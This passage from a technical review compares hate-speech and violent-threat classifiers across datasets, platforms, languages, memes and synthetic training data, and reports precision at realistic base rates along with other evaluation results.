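Training on all the data added 10 to 12 points. The gain at equal size is less certain, because much of it comes from one test set, a collection of tweets about East Asian people during the pandemic. About 97% of those tweets are hateful, and the single-dataset classifiers all scored below 20% on them. Without that test set, the equal-sized mix is still 7.5 points ahead for BERTweet and 1.9 for BERT, but slightly behind for TimeLMs and RoBERTa. The mixed samples also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, unlike the single datasets, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

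A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't hold out any dataset. The mixed versions had trained on tweets from all 12 test datasets, and the single-dataset versions on tweets from only one. The results are good evidence that one classifier can handle 12 datasets it has trained on, but they don't show how well it would handle a new one.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected new tweets from two awareness days in 2022, one for women's rights and one against homophobia and transphobia. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on these tweets after training on the small mix and 56.2% after training on all the data, the opposite of the main result. But the set has only 171 tweets, all labelled by a single annotator. Only 20 are hateful, so detecting one more would raise recall by five points.

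Comparing two datasets that both deal with sexism is more informative. BERTweet trained on one scored 87% on that dataset but 52% on the other. Both datasets had the same platform and language and covered similar topics, so the gap most likely came from differences in the annotators, their rules and how the creators found the tweets.

### Dozens of datasets with their own labels

Edman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, an open language model with four billion parameters, to answer questions such as whether a text is hateful or which group it targets. They kept each dataset's own labels and named the resulting model HIPPO.

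Edman and colleagues tested HIPPO on held-back items from nine of the datasets, which together contain 17 tasks. It did better than models trained separately on each dataset in 14 of the 17, with an average score of 70.3 against 68.0. Three of the gains were half a point or less. The largest, of 6 and 9 points, were on AMI18, a dataset of tweets about misogyny. Edman and colleagues attribute part of these two gains to an overlap with EDOS, a dataset about sexism on Reddit and Gab. The AMI18 category "discredit" means much the same as the EDOS category "derogation", so examples of one helped the model to recognise the other.

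The method needs a fairly capable model. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 71.7, while one with 0.6 billion averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no".

#### Leaving each dataset out

Edman and colleagues also ran a held-out source test. They trained nine more models, each without one of the test datasets, and compared them with the original Qwen3 answering the same questions without any fine-tuning:

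| Task | No fine-tuning | Trained on the other datasets | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AMI18, misogynous or not | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| OffensEval20, offensive or not | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| HatEval19, hateful or not | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 |
| HatEval19, two further questions about the tweet | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| HASOC19, targeted or not | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

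Training on other datasets added 6 points on average. Including labelled training examples from the target dataset added another 14, or about 70% of the total gain. In six of the 17 tasks, training on the other datasets made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

The differences between tasks closely track their labels. AMI18 kept nearly all of its gain when it was left out of training, since the training data still included other datasets about sexism. Three of the six tasks that got worse involve deciding whether an insult is targeted, and the datasets define that differently. In HatEval19, only attacks on an individual count as targeted, while HASOC19 also includes attacks on a group. The share of targeted items also differs, from about half in HatEval19 to 85% in HASOC19 and 88% in OffensEval20. A model that learned from the other datasets to label most items as targeted would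 do badly on HatEval19 even if it interpreted every tweet correctly.

These tests rarely involved a new platform. When AMI18 was left out, the fine-tuning data still contained more than a dozen other sources of tweets, and when EDOS was left out, it still contained posts from Reddit and Gab. The posts left out were also public, and Qwen3 had probably been trained on many of them before fine-tuning.

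### Moving to another language

HIPPO learned only from English data, and after the full training it was worse at classifying posts in other languages than the original Qwen3. It did especially badly on Arabic and Hindi, and on slurs, which differ between languages. It still recognised harmless sentences almost perfectly in every language. Edman and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on more harmless text before fine-tuning, but a classifier that had become less likely to label non-English text as hateful would produce the same pattern.

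Training on only 1,000 examples from each dataset did less damage. The resulting model roughly matched the original on ordinary classification and generally did better on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test particular abilities, such as handling negation. Adding more English data can therefore make a classifier worse for a multilingual service.

Older, smaller models trained only on English hate speech data can fail almost completely in other languages. Dang and colleagues trained BERT on seven English datasets and measured a macro-averaged F1 of 86.6% on English test items, 41.1% on German and 44.0% on Spanish. This was hardly better than calling every post neutral, which would score about 39% on German and 44% on Spanish given the proportions of hate in those test sets. Adding German and Vietnamese data barely helped with Spanish (45.2%), but training on all 16 datasets,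 three of them Spanish, raised the Spanish score to 76.9%. Qwen2.5-14B, a much larger multilingual model, scored 71.7% on German before any fine-tuning, so the choice of model matters here as much as the choice of datasets.

The datasets and their labelling rules changed along with the language in these tests, so not all of the drop is due to language.

### Violent threats on Parler, incels.is and YouTube

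Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, tested across platforms. They labelled 30,000 posts, about a third each from political forums on Reddit, from Parler (a right-wing site similar to Twitter) and from incels.is (a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate). A post counted as violent only if it threatened or described using physical force and was likely to cause harm, including psychological harm. News reports of violence did not count. The team called the dataset InViS and compared it with an older one of 28,643 sentences from comments on 19 YouTube videos about religion and politics.

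Only 243 of the InViS posts were violent, and 12 of those came from Reddit, so the results mainly concern Parler and incels.is. The team took all the violent items from each dataset, added an equal number of harmless ones and trained a simple classifier that looks only at which words occur and how often. These are the accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on InViS | Tested on YouTube |
|---|---:|---:|
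| InViS | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| YouTube | 68.0% | 82.2% |

Classifiers trained on the other platform scored about 10 points lower on YouTube, and 6 points lower on InViS, than those trained on the same platform. The InViS classifier scored 72.3% on YouTube, compared with 82.2% for a classifier trained on YouTube data. It scored only slightly higher on InViS itself, at 73.6%, because the YouTube data is easier to classify. These drops are modest for a program that only counts words, given that the platform, topics and labelling rules all changed, and that one dataset has whole posts and the other single sentences.

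A single classifier trained on the two merged datasets scored 81.0%. About 85% of the merged items came from YouTube, and two separate classifiers would have averaged 80.9% on the same mixture. Merging therefore neither harmed nor measurably improved performance.

#### Why threats may transfer better than hate

Whom a post targets matters less for identifying threats of violence than for identifying hate speech. Writing that a person should be hanged is a threat whether that person is a politician, a woman or another commenter, and words such as "kill" and "hang" mean much the same on Parler as on YouTube. To decide whether a post is hate speech, an annotator also needs a list of protected groups, a rule on slurs and a rule on political opponents, and datasets differ on all three.

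This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it, since they had no hate labels for the same posts. Their annotators didn't find threats easy to identify (kappa was 0.48), although the rarity of violent posts would have lowered that figure. The classifiers also missed threats that used euphemisms, coded language or references to guillotines, so the threats that transfer well are probably the blunt ones. A fair comparison would label the same posts for both threats and hate, train the same kind of classifier on each, and compare how much performance each loses on a new platform.

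### Precision at realistic base rates

Half of the items in the InViS tests were violent, compared with fewer than 1% of the posts the team originally collected. Accuracy on a balanced test doesn't show how many false alarms this difference would cause, but a short calculation does:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. On the YouTube comments, the InViS classifier had an accuracy of 72.3% and made roughly equal numbers of both kinds of mistake, so its recall was about 72.3% and its false-alarm rate about 27.7%. If it kept those rates everywhere, its precision would be:

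| Setting | Base rate of threats | Precision | False alarms for each threat found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced test | 50% | 72% | 0.4 |
| All the YouTube sentences | 4.8% | 12% | 8 |
| Parler | 1.56% | 4% | 24 |
| incels.is | 0.73% | 2% | 52 |
| Reddit politics forums | 0.12% | 0.3% | about 320 |

The classifier performs equally well in every row, but on Reddit moderators would have to read over 300 harmless posts for every threat. For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.7%, a classifier with 80% recall could flag only about 0.56% of harmless posts.

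#### One day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, tested classifiers on tweets in which hate appeared at its natural frequency. They drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022. Eight covered languages, from Arabic to Turkish, and four covered English-speaking countries. Three annotators read every tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets in a sample were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. This average gives Kenya and India each the same weight as all English-language Twitter, so it does not estimate the rate of hate across the platform.

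The team tested public hate-speech classifiers, two general language models and Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Perspective's figures for English were 95.1%, 58.9% and 10.1%.

Part of this fall occurs because average precision drops when hate is rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Ranking posts at random gives an average precision equal to the base rate. The classifiers' average precision of 9.4% was still about 13 times that.

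The rest comes from the posts themselves. Offensive tweets that were not hateful outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to one, depending on the sample, and made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier ranked as most hateful. Some of the false alarms were harmless tweets that quoted hate speech to question it. In 10 of the 12 samples, attacks on political groups were over-represented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed. Such attacks are common on Twitter but rare in academic datasets, and some definitions of hate speech don't cover them. The change in topics and definitions therefore caused much of the drop in performance. Many public hate-speech datasets consist of tweets, so the platform often didn't change.

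Tonneau and colleagues then compared the targets of hate in each sample with the targets that academic datasets cover for that language or country. Average precision was higher where the two matched better, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled examples available had no significant relationship with performance. There are only twelve data points, and the samples differ in other ways too, but the finding suggests that adding a few thousand tweets on subjects the corpus lacks would help more than adding another 50,000 on the usual subjects.

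Human review can make up for low precision, but moderators would have to read many tweets. If they checked the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most samples. If they checked 10%, they would usually find 70% to 90%, but only 40% in Turkish. In English alone, that 10% came to 5.1 million tweets a day.

These results cover one day on one platform, and some samples contain very little hate, such as the Kenyan one, which has 31 hateful tweets. The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and platforms have private classifiers that also use user reports and account history. Newer models may do better, but a balanced benchmark can't show how much better.

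### Memes on a different topic

The sharpest drops are for memes. *VModA* compares existing classifiers on Facebook's Hateful Memes, which cover many kinds of hate, and on HarMeme, which is about COVID-19. Pro-Cap comes in two versions, one trained on each dataset, while ExplainHM learned from HarMeme. Their F1 scores were:

| Classifier | Trained on | Facebook memes | HarMeme |
|---|---|---:|---:|
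| Pro-Cap | Facebook memes | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| Pro-Cap | HarMeme | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| ExplainHM | HarMeme | 22.2% | 70.3% |

Nearly all of the loss is in recall. The Pro-Cap version trained on HarMeme found 5% of the hateful Facebook memes, and the version trained on Facebook memes found 9% of the harmful ones in HarMeme. Their accuracy was still about 61%, but the reported scores imply that a program that labels every meme harmless would get about 62% on the Facebook memes and 65% on HarMeme.

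The topic, the label and how the creators obtained the memes all changed together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A classifier trained to detect harmful claims about the pandemic is unlikely to flag a meme that attacks a religion.

VModA's own system was not trained on memes. Its accuracy was 63% to 70% on the Facebook memes and 66% to 74% on HarMeme. This was more even across the two datasets than the trained classifiers' accuracy, but lower than theirs on HarMeme. Its published F1 scores shouldn't be compared with its rivals' much lower scores on unfamiliar memes, because the precision, recall and accuracy figures are consistent only if the system's F1 is for harmless memes and the rivals' F1 is for hateful ones.

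### Checklists against fine-tuning

A system that uses explicit questions might transfer better to other datasets than one that learns the patterns in one dataset. Girón and colleagues tested this with xList-Hate, in which a language model answers ten questions about a post and a decision tree turns the answers into a label. For each of eight language models, they trained the tree on one of three datasets and tested it on four others, then did the same with a fine-tuned version of the model.

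Fine-tuning was better on the dataset used for training in nearly every case. On the other datasets the results were mixed. This table counts which method had the higher average ROC-AUC there:

| Training dataset | Checklist better | Fine-tuning better | Fine-tuned models' ROC-AUC elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| HateXplain | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
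| Stormfront | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0.79 to 0.87 |

Girón and colleagues emphasise a relative score, which divides a classifier's result on a new dataset by its result on the dataset it was trained on. The checklist is usually more robust by this measure, but the measure favours weak classifiers. With the smallest model and Measuring Hate Speech as training data, the checklist had a ROC-AUC of 0.64 on that dataset and 0.68 on the others, giving it a relative score above 100%. The fine-tuned model fell from 0.89 to 0.85, but it was far more useful on every dataset.

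The checklist mainly helps by avoiding the worst failures, at least with capable models. Mistral-24B, fine-tuned on HateXplain, scored 0.92 on that dataset but 0.66 on others, and its 0.52 on HateCheck was close to chance. With the checklist, the same model averaged 0.90 on the other datasets.

The training dataset made a large difference too. Models fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, which covers three platforms, transferred best. That fits the idea that variety helps, but it is also the largest of the three datasets. Stormfront comes from a white supremacist forum, so testing between it and the other two changes the platform as well as the topics and labelling rules. HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech both include Twitter posts, and HateCheck doesn't come from a platform. Even a ROC-AUC of 0.90 doesn't show how many false alarms an operator would get.

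### Synthetic training data

If the right examples are scarce, a builder can have language models write them, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *PersonaHate*. They used GPT-4o to infer short descriptions of the kinds of people who wrote hateful posts on 4chan, and added general descriptions from an existing collection. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which 2,285 of these characters expressed positive or negative views of 34 groups. Six automated judges labelled the results, and a text counted as hate if at least four agreed. The training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

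The team trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on this data alone and tested it on four outside datasets. For comparison, they included Cardiff-RoBERTa, a classifier built from the 13 datasets of tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados had merged, and Llama-3.1-70B, a large general model without special training. The scores are F1:

| Test dataset | DeBERTa-v3, synthetic data | Cardiff-RoBERTa, 13 datasets | Llama-3.1-70B |
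|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HateBenchSet | 88.9% | 82.7% | 89.1% |
| HateXplain | 71.3% | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| Davidson | 78.8% | 90.8% | 83.9% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 70.9% | 68.8% | 72.3% |
| Average | 77.5% | 78.5% | 81.1% |

On average, the synthetic data did almost as well as 13 human-labelled datasets. The comparison puts the synthetic data at a disadvantage, because Cardiff-RoBERTa's training sources included Davidson, HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech. Only HateBenchSet was new to it. But HateBenchSet closely resembles the synthetic training data, since it also consists of text written by language models and covers 34 groups. DeBERTa-v3 scored at least 10 points lower on each of the three datasets of human posts.

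Two choices made the tests easier. The team removed all the "offensive" items, which cut Davidson's dataset from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. Offensive tweets were the main source of false alarms in the random Twitter samples, so the tests barely measure the problem a moderator is most likely to have. The team also chose the rule of four votes out of six because it worked best on HateXplain, so that dataset wasn't completely unseen.

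The study has better evidence on the variety of training texts than on their realism. DeBERTa-v3 averaged 64.5% when trained on 2,000 texts from one generator about one group, and 72.6% when trained on 2,000 texts from eight generators about 34 groups. One passage in the paper reports a gain of only 1.7 points, but the results table and the significance test both give 8.1. This test supports mixing more strongly than the equal-size test with 13 Twitter datasets because, unlike that test, it took no training texts from the datasets used for testing.

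#### Updating a classifier for new topics

Zhang and colleagues also looked at changes over time, using a benchmark of hate about recent subjects, including vaccines, masks, the attack on the US Capitol and the war in Ukraine. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller relative of the 70B model, scored 61.0% on it, and 76.7% after fine-tuning on 540 synthetic texts about the same subjects. Cardiff-RoBERTa rose from 61.1% to 72.7%.

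The researchers knew the topics when they generated the texts, so they tested how quickly a classifier can be updated, not how well it handles an unexpected subject. This is still useful, because a platform that notices a new kind of abuse could generate a few hundred examples within a day. But it would need real posts, labelled by people, to check that the update worked.

### Hateful video and speech

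None of these studies tested a hateful-video or spoken-abuse classifier on an unseen dataset. The nearest evidence is the experiment with trimmed HateMM videos, in which a classifier trained on hateful excerpts found only 39% of the hateful videos when given them whole. Only the editing differed, while the platform, topics and annotators were the same, so performance could easily drop as much on another site.

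Existing datasets allow a first test across platforms. A builder could relabel a sample of HateMM's BitChute videos and of the YouTube videos in the English part of MultiHateClip under one definition, then train a classifier on each dataset and test it on the other. The test would need to account for clip length, since some HateMM videos last over an hour.

For speech, testing between DeToxy and the English part of MuTox would keep the language constant. Testing a DeToxy classifier on ADIMA's Hindi recordings would change both the language and the label, from toxicity to profanity, so a low score would be hard to interpret. Running a text classifier on automatic transcripts of the same recordings would also help. If it does as well on the new dataset as the audio classifier, the audio classifier is probably adding little beyond the words, and the builder could use the much larger supply of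 text datasets instead.
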